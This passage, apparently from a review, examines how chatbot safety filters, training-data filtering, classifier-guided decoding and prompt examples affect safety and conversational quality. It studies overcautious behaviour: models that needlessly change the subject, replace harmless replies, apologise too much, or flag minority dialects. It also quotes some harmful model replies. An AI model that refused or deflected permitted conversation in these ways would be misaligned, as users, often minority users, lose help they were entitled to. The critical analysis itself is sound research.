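| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Far fewer parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No training on dialogue datasets | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The figures for individual replies exclude the start of each conversation. A conversation counts as won if BlenderBot did better on most of the remaining replies. This exaggerates the differences. When each reply is counted separately, the 93% falls to 82%.

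No procedure was best for every pair of models. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense, which is more obvious to someone talking to it than to someone reading a transcript later. Differences in length stood out most when raters saw two whole conversations side by side. Ratings per reply are therefore likely to be more sensitive when a safety method sometimes makes the model incoherent, but a method that makes the model repetitive needs ratings per conversation.

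A single reply is especially weak evidence about engagingness. BlenderBot's win rates tended to be closer to 50% in the first one or two replies than later, perhaps because conversations open with greetings. It did very badly against the smaller model on the first reply, possibly because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. A single-turn test would have measured only that reply. One reply also can't show whether a chatbot repeats itself or contradicts what it said earlier.

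Ratings of whole conversations were biased toward the later replies, so an early mistake may lower a chatbot's rating less than a mistake at the end. Ratings of the same chatbot also varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues had to test all four models at the same time.

### Longer replies and higher scores

The first row of Smith and colleagues' table compares standard BlenderBot, which must write at least 20 word pieces per reply, with the same model without that minimum. Their perplexity is identical because only the length requirement differs. Raters who compared two conversations preferred the version with longer replies 77% of the time, but when raters scored one chatbot at a time, it won only 55% to 58% of the time. A good part of the preference therefore seems to come from seeing the two lengths side by side, which ordinary users never do.

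Safety methods often change the length of replies. A refusal may be one sentence, and an explanation of why a remark is hurtful may be a paragraph, so either can shift a quality score for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, an open chatbot, to stop harmful replies even after starting them, a method they call Deep-Align. They scored the model on Just-Eval, which rates answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as engagement. After fine-tuning, the engagement score rose from 3.93 to 4.42 (4.36 in their main results), and the average reply grew from 179 words to 227. To test whether length explained the higher score, they instructed the fine-tuned model to write less.

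| Model | Average length in words | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, original | 179 | 3.93 |
| Vicuna with Deep-Align | 227 | 4.42 |
| The same, told to write less | 180 | 4.31 |
| The same | 159 | 4.29 |
| The same | 153 | 4.24 |

When its replies were almost the same length as the original model's, the fine-tuned model kept 0.38 of its 0.49-point lead. Length therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain, or about an eighth if one starts from 4.36. An instruction to be brief may change style as well as length, so the test is imperfect, but Wang and colleagues are probably right to call length a minor issue here.

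They attribute most of the gain to tone. The fine-tuning data included polite answers to harmless questions, and the model picked up openings like "Of course! I'm happy to help." When they fine-tuned Vicuna on those polite answers alone, with no safety examples, it scored even higher, at 4.46. The gain is therefore not evidence that safety training made Vicuna more engaging. Ratings of separate answers also cannot show whether people would still enjoy such an opening if it began every reply. Over the same fine-tuning, Vicuna's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.6% to 11.0%, a loss that the engagement score does not reflect.

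### What counts as a trade-off

On a graph with safety along the bottom and quality up the side, each system is one point. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. At a required safety level s, its height is

Q*(s) = the highest quality of any available system with safety of at least s.

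As s rises, Q* stays level or falls, because a stricter safety requirement can only rule out systems. There is a trade-off where Q* falls, since more safety then means lower quality.

In a hypothetical example, three systems answer the same 100 messages. Raters mark each reply as toxic or not and score its quality from 0 to 100.

| System | What it does | Non-toxic replies | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
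| Plain | Always gives its own reply | 80 | 60 |
| Blank | Always says "I don't know how to respond" | 100 | 10 |
| Filtered | Gives Plain's reply unless a classifier flags it, and then gives Blank's | 95 | 50 |

The classifier in Filtered caught 15 of Plain's 20 toxic replies and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. Filtered therefore uses 80 of Plain's replies and 20 of Blank's. If the flagged replies were of average quality, Filtered's average quality score is (80 × 60 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 50.

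None of the three dominates another, and Blank has the best safety score, so a safety score means little without a quality score. A useful baseline for Filtered is a system that replaces Plain's replies at random. To reach 95 non-toxic replies, that system would have to replace 75 of the 100, and its average quality would drop to (25 × 60 + 75 × 10) / 100 = 22.5. Filtered is just as safe with a quality of 50, so it moves the frontier outwards by offering a combination of safety and quality that was not available before. A method that did no better than random replacement would not be worth the loss in quality.

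Making the classifier stricter moves the system along the frontier, from one acceptable compromise to another. For example, a stricter classifier might catch 18 of the 20 toxic replies but also flag 17 harmless ones, which gives 98 non-toxic replies and an average quality of 42.5. If someone instead retrained Plain so that it gave 95 non-toxic replies and kept its quality of 60, the frontier would move outwards again, and the retrained model would dominate both Plain and Filtered.

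Real graphs of this kind need careful reading. Blank is perfectly safe only in the sense that it is never toxic. If a user writes that he has taken an overdose, "I don't know how to respond" is a dangerous answer. The two axes may also come from different conversations. Xu and colleagues measured safety on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot, but engagingness in separate chats. A filter that rarely triggers in friendly conversations can then appear to have little effect on engagingness, even if it makes replies in hostile conversations much less engaging.

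### A filter that grades itself

If the classifier inside Filtered had also been used to grade the replies, the system would have scored 100 instead of 95. Filtered had already replaced every reply the classifier flagged, so the five toxic replies that remained were ones the classifier had missed. Xu and colleagues point out that using a different classifier doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. They recommend using only human judgement to evaluate two-stage systems.

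Training and safety evaluation also commonly overlap in less obvious ways. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, label examples for new classifiers and grade the finished models, so its errors went unnoticed at every step. In Meade and colleagues' comparison, the method with the highest safety score had learned from two of the three datasets used to train the classifier that scored it, which may explain part of its lead.

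Quality scores can be circular too. Leong and Lee used UniEval both to pick the examples for training Llama 2 7B to write better replies and to confirm the improvement (coherence rose from 0.78 to 0.89). Their human comparison is better evidence. Five people judged the new replies against the original model's, and the new ones won 59% of the time and lost 19%.

### When a test finds no unsafe reply

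A model may be unsafe even if it passes a test without a single failure. Meade and colleagues warn that safety measures have only "positive predictive power": they can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot prove that there is none. One can still calculate how much a test without failures rules out.

Suppose that each reply has the same probability p of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance that n replies in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

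(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a test of 180 replies finds none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as 1.7%. At any higher rate, a test of that size would find no unsafe replies less than one time in twenty. After 1,000 safe replies, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 unsafe replies per million. Ruling out a rate above the 160 per million assumed earlier for ChatGPT, with the same confidence, would take about 18,750 replies with none unsafe.

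Even these bounds are optimistic. They hold only if the judge notices every unsafe reply. If it notices only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The trials must also be independent. A test of 1,000 messages that reword the same ten questions may provide little more information than ten trials, and ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. The test messages must also be a fair sample of what users will send. Attackers look for messages that work, so a clean result on a random sample can't be used to bound how often attacks will succeed.

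## What happens to a conversation when unsafe replies are filtered out or replaced?

A two-stage system leaves the dialogue model unchanged and adds a separate safety classifier. The classifier first checks the user's message. If the message passes, the model writes a reply, and the classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. If either check fails, the system sends a substitute reply.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of substitute. The canned reply was fixed and noncommittal. It began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for sharing. The non sequitur was an offer to talk about something else, with a topic picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. In one test conversation, a person said they made fun of old people and called them gross. Unfiltered BlenderBot agreed, while the two-stage version suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

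In a longer conversation, the substitute reply becomes part of the context, so the model can continue if the user accepts the new topic. In single-turn dialogue, the substitute is all the user gets. That is tolerable if the user mocked old people, but useless if they asked a harmless question that triggered the filter by mistake.

### How often a filter replaces a harmless reply

Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies, 1% of them unsafe. A filter catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones.

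| | Unsafe replies | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 100 | 9,900 |
| Replaced by the filter | 90 | 297 |
| Shown to the user | 10 | 9,603 |

The filter cuts the number of unsafe replies that users see from 100 to 10. To do so, it replaces 387 replies, of which 297 (77%) are harmless. Harmless replies outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, so even a 3% false-alarm rate replaces more harmless replies than unsafe ones.

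More generally, if a share π of replies is unsafe, and the filter flags a share r of the unsafe replies and a share f of the safe ones, then the share of substitutions that are justified is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the example, the share of substitutions that are justified is 0.009 / 0.0387, or about 23%. For half of them to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. If users were hostile and 45% of replies were unsafe, roughly the rate for unfiltered BlenderBot under provocation, 96% of the substitutions made by the filter in the example would be justified.

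The example also leaves out the check on the user's message. If that check wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages, independently of the check on the reply, 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% of harmless exchanges would end in a substitute reply.

### BlenderBot behind a filter

The 2020 study by Xu and colleagues was the founding experiment on how such a filter affects conversation. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, but the study is still worth knowing in detail because it measured both safety and engagingness for many versions of one chatbot. According to the paper, no one had compared such models on both measures before.

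Safety is the share of replies judges marked OK on the 180 fixed conversations with provocative users (the adversarial contexts). Engagingness is the ACUTE-EVAL win rate against unfiltered BlenderBot in separate, friendly chats. All two-stage versions used non sequiturs. An asterisk marks the only statistically significant difference in engagingness.

| Filter added to BlenderBot | Replies judged OK, adversarial contexts | Preferred to unfiltered BlenderBot | Replies replaced in friendly chats |
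|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Older classifier from 2019 | 78.2% | 55 to 45 | 4.9% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45 to 55 | 2.6% |
| Safety classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 83.9% | 51 to 49 | 0.3% |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 37 to 63* | 8.0% |
| Safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50 to 50 | 8.0% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial dialogue | 94.4% | 47 to 53 | 0.3% |
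| The same, with topic classifier | 96.6% | 51 to 49 | 4.8% |

The ordinary safety classifier raised the number of acceptable replies from 99 out of 180 to 157. The classifier trained on adversarial dialogue raised it to 170, the best result of any single classifier, and interrupted friendly chats far less often than the ordinary one. Because it made fewer mistakes in both kinds of conversation, it moved the frontier described in the previous section outwards.

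The topic classifier flags politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, whether or not anyone has been offensive. On its own it prevented fewer unsafe replies than the safety classifiers did, and it was the only filter that made the chatbot significantly less engaging.

The adversarial classifier may have led partly because the test conversations, though new to it, came from the same collection as its training data. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, added a test much closer to single-turn dialogue, in which each model answered 180 comments from a Wikipedia toxicity dataset. Judges accepted 67.8% of unfiltered BlenderBot's replies, 98.3% with the ordinary safety classifier and 97.8% with the adversarial one. The adversarial classifier had no advantage on this test, although the ordinary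 one left little room for improvement.

Even the best filters missed some unsafe replies. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, BlenderBot answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the adversarial classifier did not flag the reply. Neither the question nor the answer contains a word that would normally trigger a classifier. Many people would also consider the reply merely rude, so a filter strict enough to block it would probably block many acceptable opinions.

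### Did the extra safety cost nothing?

Xu and colleagues conclude that their best filter offers strong protection without affecting engagingness, and they recommend it. The result for friendly users is believable, but it provides very little evidence about how people feel when the filter intervenes.

In the friendly chats, this filter replaced 0.3% of replies. If the chatbot wrote seven replies per conversation, as in the adversarial chats, about 2% of conversations contained a substitute. In the other 98%, the judges were comparing BlenderBot with itself. Even if every conversation with a substitute had lost, the expected win rate would have dropped only from 50% to 49%.

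The filter replaced a much larger share of replies in the adversarial contexts, where the judges rated only safety, not conversational quality. The share of acceptable replies rose by 39.4 percentage points, so the filter must have replaced at least about 39% of replies.

Some users swear because they are upset, and others ask serious questions about racism or abuse. Their messages look more like the adversarial contexts than like small talk, and nobody measured how much worse their conversations became. I would accept this design if there were no such users, because developers want a filter that leaves friendly conversations alone, and someone goading a chatbot into racism has little claim to an engaging partner.

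The comparisons also probably had too few judgements to detect a true loss of four or five points. Elsewhere in the study, a result of 40 to 60 was statistically significant and 45 to 55 was not. If every comparison had about the same number of independent judgements, each must have had roughly 100 to 380, which gives a margin of error of five to ten points.

The versions that replaced more replies are a better test of how much filtering harms conversation, but their results are hard to reconcile. The topic filter lost 37 to 63. When Xu and colleagues added the safety classifier to it, the result was 50 to 50, although the combined system also replaced 8.0% of replies. A second filter can only add substitutions, so it should not have made the chatbot more engaging. Xu and colleagues write that they don't know why it did.

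Chance may explain the result. With 100 judgements per comparison, a 13-point gap between two systems is just within what chance could produce, though with 380 it would be well outside. Smith and colleagues later found that ratings of the same chatbot varied a good deal from day to day, which could also have contributed. The four versions that replaced at least 4.8% of replies won 48% of the time on average. On this evidence, people making small talk may not much mind a chatbot that occasionally changes the subject, though someone who wants help with a task probably would.

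### Removing unsafe examples from the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning to write unsafe replies. The simplest way is to run a safety classifier over the training data and delete what it flags. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of this on smaller models with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One version deleted every example in which the classifier flagged the context or the reply. The other deleted everything by any author if the classifier flagged more than 12% of their posts.

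They also tested a method they call "baked-in" safety. It keeps the unsafe message in the training data but replaces the reply to it with a safe one, such as a non sequitur, to teach the model how to respond to abuse. For the small model, they replaced the replies in half of the flagged examples and discarded the other half.

| Training data of the small model | Replies flagged, Reddit conversations | F1 word overlap, friendly conversations |
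|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.9% | 0.153 |
| Without the flagged authors | 11.1% | 0.157 |
| Without the flagged examples | 5.8% | 0.154 |
| With baked-in non sequiturs | 0.05% | 0.072 |

Filtering the data by author removed 70% of it, while filtering by individual example removed only 30% but worked better. Xu and colleagues infer that many unsafe posts come from people who are usually inoffensive. Neither method lowered F1, so filtering did not reduce conversational quality by this measure.

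However, F1 does not measure what a model loses when text is deleted from its training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that word lists of this kind remove harmless writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. It also compares four training-data filters with three safety classifiers meant for finished models, and finds that three of the filters agree only weakly with any of the classifiers. A developer who uses one of these filters may therefore delete much text that a safety classifier would have passed and keep much that it would flag.

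The small baked-in model almost never produced a flagged reply, but it changed the subject so often, even in friendly conversations, that its F1 fell by more than half. Perplexity alone would not have revealed this problem, since it rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. Presumably the model gave a high probability to opening with a non sequitur, but once given the first word or two of the human reply, it could predict the rest about as well as before.

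Further training on polite dialogues brought F1 back up to 0.187, but it also raised the share of flagged replies from 0.05% to 13.2%. When Xu and colleagues mixed enough non sequiturs into this later training, the share fell to 0.2% and F1 barely changed, at 0.186. The overcaution therefore depended on the proportion of non sequiturs in the training data and was avoidable.

### How often should a model change the subject?

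With the full-sized BlenderBot, Xu and colleagues varied how heavily the training weighted non sequiturs.

| Weight on non sequiturs | Replies that changed the subject, Reddit | Replies flagged, Reddit | F1, friendly conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% | 0.187 |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% | 0.186 |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% | 0.187 |

Models that changed the subject more often gave fewer flagged replies, while their F1 scores stayed flat. But F1 was measured on friendly conversations, in which even the most cautious of these models changed the subject only 0.2% of the time. On Reddit, that model did so in 66.1% of its replies (the 2021 version of the study gives 95.8% for a model of the same name). Since the classifier had flagged only about 30% of the Reddit training examples, more than half of those changes of subject were probably unnecessary. Another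 model, trained with non sequiturs from the beginning, changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies on Reddit and 0.4% in friendly conversations. Although it would rarely have stayed on topic with someone who talked like an ordinary Reddit user, judges who read its friendly chats found it about as engaging as BlenderBot (45 to 55, not significant).

Baked-in safety needs no second model at the time of use, and nobody can remove it from a released model simply by switching off a filter. But it protected less well against provocation. On the adversarial contexts, judges accepted 75.6% of the fine-tuned model's replies, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter. Tests on single toxic comments would not have shown this advantage, because there the fine-tuned model scored 99.4% and the filter 98.3%, a difference of two replies.

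The comparison between canned replies and non sequiturs also comes from baked-in models. The version that learned the canned reply lost to BlenderBot 40 to 60, a significant difference. The version that learned non sequiturs lost 46 to 54, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that non sequiturs are more engaging, which they find intuitive because a new topic can start a conversation.

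The canned replies may explain some of the loss, but they can hardly explain all of it. In friendly test conversations, the model used its canned reply 1.2% of the time. At that rate, about 8% of chats with seven replies would contain one, and if the model had lost all of those chats, its win rate would have dropped to 46%, not 40%. The model may have given its canned apology more often to live partners, its other replies may have become duller, or the rest of the loss may be due to chance. The six-point gap between the two versions is also small enough to be due to chance.

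Other researchers have directly compared ways of answering abuse. In work that Xu and colleagues review, people enjoyed a chatbot more when it responded with an apology and some emotion than when it evaded the abuse or retaliated. Another team found that changing the subject while using the person's name was the most effective way to prevent further abuse. A third found that the best answer depended on the kind of offence. The reply that users enjoy most may therefore differ from the one that calms them down, and one fixed substitute is unlikely to suit every case.

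### Who sets off the false alarms?

An average false-alarm rate doesn't show whether some users are wrongly flagged more often than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They compared error rates for tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Among tweets that people had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. In the second collection, the false-alarm rates for abuse were 26.0% and 4.5%.

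The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). Most tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", and the share was especially high for this dialect, so a classifier that flagged nearly every tweet in the dialect would usually agree with the labels. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured Black users.

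These rates would probably be lower in ordinary chats, because the researchers who built the first collection searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database. Sap and colleagues also inferred dialect from the words in each tweet, which is an imperfect guide to who wrote it. But they found a smaller gap in the same direction in tweets from people who had reported their own race, where the first classifier labelled tweets by African American authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) independently found racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

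Much of the problem seems to start with the people who label the data. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, workers answered yes 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers given this information may have answered no only to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the information corrected real misunderstandings, some tweets labeled offensive in the datasets are harmless, and the actual false-alarm rates are even higher than the published ones.

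In a two-stage system, such errors can spoil conversations for some users while barely changing the average. Suppose a filter wrongly replaces 3% of safe replies overall, and one user in ten sets off false alarms five times as often as the rest. The filter then wrongly replaces 10.7% of safe replies for that group and 2.1% for everyone else. Over 20 safe replies, the chance of at least one needless substitute is 90% for a user in the group and 35% for any other user. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on their data may be biased against some groups. Such a bias could not have shown up in their engagingness scores, which are averaged over all the chats.

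*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on the text itself. It tested four methods of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic, and two steered the model as it generated text. The team took harmless tweets in African American English and their equivalents in White-aligned English, gave each detoxified model the first half of each tweet, and asked workers to compare its continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2.

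All four methods reduced toxicity, but they generally reduced quality too. The loss in topic, fluency and style was larger for African American English. The biggest loss was in topic, as every method made the model more likely to go off topic. Differences in subject matter can't easily explain the larger loss for African American English, because the tweets came in matched pairs. The workers may have been poor judges of fluency in a dialect they didn't speak, but their judgments of whether a continuation stayed on topic are probably more reliable.

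The mechanism is much the same for all four methods. If the labelled data associate a dialect or words for minorities with toxicity, a model that learns to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid that language. One steering method doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Xu, Pathak and colleagues also mention Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, so Muslim users could not talk to it about their own religion.

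GPT-2 and the classifiers of 2019 are obsolete, but recent audits find related faults in newer tools. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, with five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as too many replies arguing against hatred and too many reclaimed slurs. They also missed hatred expressed without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. A stricter threshold would catch more of that hatred but raise more false alarms, so reducing both errors requires better classifiers. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

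Replacing an old classifier with a large language model doesn't reliably solve this. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised moderation models on reclaimed slurs, and found that their agreement with human judgement was close to chance and often below it. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best among the general-purpose models, and neither type was consistently better than the other. Whether a Black user gets an answer or a change of subject could therefore depend on which filter is used.

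These audits scored classifiers on separate texts, so they don't show how much worse a user's conversation gets. But they are a reason not to assume that the low false-alarm rate in BlenderBot's friendly chats would hold for everyone.

Training a model to reply safely does not avoid the problem if the training relies on biased scores. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, which score replies during preference training, and found cases in which a model reversed its ranking of replies after the researchers translated them into African American Language. One translated reply was a refusal to promote discriminatory ideas, in which "It goes against my values" became "It go against ma values".

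## Can a model be steered to a safe reply without losing coherence?

A filter can only accept or replace a finished reply, but developers can also change how the model writes it. They can adjust the probability of each next word, train the model on good answers to hostile messages, or include such answers in the prompt. A newer approach changes the network's activations as it writes. When one of these methods works, a user who writes something offensive gets a real answer instead of a canned apology or a new topic.

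### Guiding each word with a classifier

At each step of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every word piece in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding picks one piece. (The examples below treat pieces as whole words.) In classifier-guided decoding, a safety score changes these probabilities before a piece is picked.

A separate classifier makes this slow, because it has to evaluate the text again for every candidate word. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, instead gave a single network two outputs. One is the usual next-word probability, P_LM. The other estimates, for all words at once, the probability P_safe that the text is safe if that word comes next. Director then chooses word w with probability

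P(w) = (1/Z) × P_LM(w) × P_safe(w)^γ,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and γ sets the weight of the safety score. At γ = 0, the model writes as if it had no classifier. At γ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule: the probability of a word, given that the text must be safe, is proportional to the word's ordinary probability times the probability that the text is safe with that word in it.

Training alternates between ordinary text, which trains the first output, and text labelled safe or unsafe, which trains the second. Both also change the part of the network that the two outputs share.

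Arora and colleagues tested Director on a small BlenderBot that had been trained only on Reddit. They gave it toxic Wikipedia comments and had an independent classifier judge the replies. Director raised the share of replies rated safe from 60.7% to 90.3%. A version with the language model frozen reached only 77.5%, which suggests much of the gain came from changes to the language model. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the original model and 2.0 for FUDGE, an earlier method with a separate classifier.

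F1 word overlap fell only slightly, from 0.159 to 0.156, but it was measured on friendly conversations. It shows that Director does little harm to small talk, but doesn't measure the quality of replies to toxic comments. Human judges compared 150 pairs of those replies. They rated 107 of Director's replies safe and 54 of the original model's, and they preferred Director's reply 67 times and the original's 17 times, with 66 ties. Director's lead of 50 votes is close to its lead of 53 safe replies, so the judges may have preferred its replies simply because they were safer.

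### How a safe reply becomes vague

Suppose a user writes, "People from the next village are too lazy to hold a job," and the reply so far is "The people there are". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only four words can come next. The last three columns give the probability of each word under different values of γ.

| Next word | Safety score | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.02 | 50% | 4% | 0.1% |
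| unemployed | 0.20 | 30% | 23% | 6% |
| nice | 0.95 | 15% | 55% | 70% |
| fine | 0.95 | 5% | 18% | 23% |

For "unemployed" at γ = 1, the product is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The four products add up to 0.26, and 0.06 / 0.26 is about 23%.

The most likely reply repeats the insult without guidance and becomes "The people there are nice" with it, which is inoffensive but hardly answers the message. A better reply would have been "The people there are unemployed because the mill closed". In this example, the classifier gives "unemployed" a low score because the word appeared mostly in insults in its training data, and it scores the word before the rest of the sentence is generated. A filter applied to the whole sentence might have accepted it. Lowering γ would make "unemployed" more likely, but it would also make "lazy" more likely.

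### Using the model's own knowledge of abuse

A method called Self-Debias needs no classifier and no training. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, start from the idea that a model that has read a great deal of abuse has some ability to recognise it. At each step, the model calculates the next-word probabilities twice, once for the text as it stands and once with a line in front announcing that what follows contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. The added line encourages abuse, so abusive words should become more likely. For each word w, the method takes the difference

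Δ(w) = P(w | text) − P(w | added line and text)

and sets the new probability in proportion to

α(Δ(w)) × P(w | text).

The factor α is 1 if Δ is zero or positive, so the method does not penalise words that the added line makes less likely. If Δ is negative, α is less than 1, and in the strictest version it is 0, which rules the word out.

In the example above, suppose the added line raises the probability of "lazy" from 50% to 70% and lowers the probabilities of the other three words. The strictest version then removes "lazy" and keeps the others in their original proportions, so "unemployed" becomes the most likely word at 60%. Self-Debias keeps this informative answer because the model did not associate "unemployed" with abuse. If it had, Self-Debias would have made that word less likely too.

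The method therefore depends on how well the model recognises abuse. Schick and colleagues tested this by showing models a text and asking whether it contained one of six attributes, such as a threat or profanity. The largest GPT-2 was right 72.7% of the time and the largest T5, a Google model, 87.3%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. Perspective API supplied the reference answers, so its mistakes affect these figures.

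### Training on good replies

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model what to say to someone who has just insulted a village, which lowering the probability of bad words doesn't do. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) supplies a training set of about 42,000 conversations in which one speaker says something unethical, rude or dangerous and the other gives constructive feedback, guided by social rules of thumb. An invented example of such a rule is "It's unfair to judge people by where they live."

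In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) study what happens after a speaker says something unsafe and the other person objects. They took four-message excerpts, each ending in an unsafe message, from the conversations in which Xu and colleagues' workers had provoked chatbots. One group of workers wrote an objection to the last message, and another wrote a polite reply that accepted the objection. After checks, 7,881 dialogues remained.

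A model trained only on these dialogues would apologise far too much. Almost every reply in them accepts a criticism, so the training data contain no examples of when an apology is out of place. Ung and colleagues therefore gave equal weight in training to Blended Skill Talk, a collection of friendly conversations.

The mixture works only if the model can't use some irrelevant clue to distinguish the two datasets. The friendly conversations originally came with personas, short descriptions of the speakers, and the recovery dialogues had none. With the personas left in, 25% of the model's replies in general conversation contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those were appropriate, so about 15% of the replies contained a needless "sorry". The model had presumably learned to treat a missing persona as a sign that someone had complained.

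Without the personas, the fine-tuned BlenderBot kept nearly all of its ordinary ability. On friendly conversations, F1 fell from 0.164 to 0.160 and perplexity rose from 11.6 to 11.8. When someone objected to an unsafe message, it apologised about 90% of the time, compared with 19% before fine-tuning. Judges thought its replies were more likely to lead to a civil conversation than the original model's, by 83 to 17, and than those of BlenderBot with a safety filter, by 81 to 19. The filtered version tends to change the subject, which is a poor response to a complaint.

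### Putting safe replies in the prompt

Meade and colleagues left the model unchanged and gave it examples to imitate. Their method searches the ProsocialDialog training set for conversations that resemble the user's message and puts ten of them at the start of the prompt, closest match first, followed by the user's message. The model continues the text and tends to answer as the examples do. A developer who discovers a new kind of attack can add a few suitable conversations to the collection without retraining anything.

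Even randomly chosen examples can make replies safer. On DiaSafety's single messages, ten random conversations raised OPT-6.7B's share of safe replies from 57.8% to 68.3%. This was about half the gain from ten conversations chosen by a search that compares meanings, which raised the share to 77.6%. A collection of only ten conversations also reduced toxicity substantially.

The researchers also shuffled the safe replies among the ten examples, so that a reply to sexism might follow a remark about theft. This did not worsen the results, and they infer that models may need only surface patterns from the examples. Telling the model to be helpful and harmless was much less effective (62.1%), perhaps because OPT had not been trained to follow instructions.

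### Five versions of OPT-6.7B

Meade and colleagues compared all four methods on DiaSafety, using the same base model. The safety figures come from the classifier that also takes the user's message as input, and the coherence figures come from DEB.

| Version of OPT-6.7B | Safe replies | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% |
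| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.4% |
| Director | 79.8% | 72.0% |

Retrieved examples did better than fine-tuning and Self-Debias on both safety and coherence. They raised the share of safe replies by about 20 percentage points and lowered coherence by one point, about as much as it varies between repeated runs. Director was 2.2 points safer than retrieved examples but 15 points less coherent.

Even Director's small lead in safety is doubtful, because Director shared training data with the classifier that graded it. Retrieved examples did better than Director on two other classifiers, by 86.1% to 85.3% and by 69.2% to 65.5%. Director did better on Perspective API and the word list, which don't take the user's message into account.

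Director had seemed to barely reduce conversational quality in its original test, which used friendly conversations. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Quality most likely suffers mainly when the user is hostile, because the classifier should have little effect on small talk. When a user claimed that the Chinese would cheat at anything, OPT with Director answered, "Your opinion is quite wrong." This reply is safe and on topic, but it gives the user nothing to think about.

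The fine-tuned model lost nearly as much coherence, although its training included three sets of ordinary conversations to prevent excessive apologies. When a message asked whether it really thought Black people were genetically inferior, its reply called the question a bit racist and proposed an intervention "for this friend", though nobody had mentioned a friend. The phrase probably came from its training conversations. Adding ordinary conversations to the training can preserve a model's ordinary chat while its replies to hostile messages remain incoherent.

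The two methods that retrained OPT each reduced coherence by about 15 points, while the two that left the model unchanged each reduced it by less than three. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, but fine-tuning and retrieval both drew on ProsocialDialog, and the same kind of reply reduced coherence less as an example in the prompt than as training data.

Retrieval requires the model to read ten extra conversations before every reply, even when the user has asked something harmless. Its replies also resembled one another more than the base model's did, and some were still bad. After a user called it a "stupid tryhard", OPT-6.7B with ten safe examples told the user to admit to not being very good at anything. It answered a message about wanting to die partly as though it were the suicidal person, and said that it felt like a burden.

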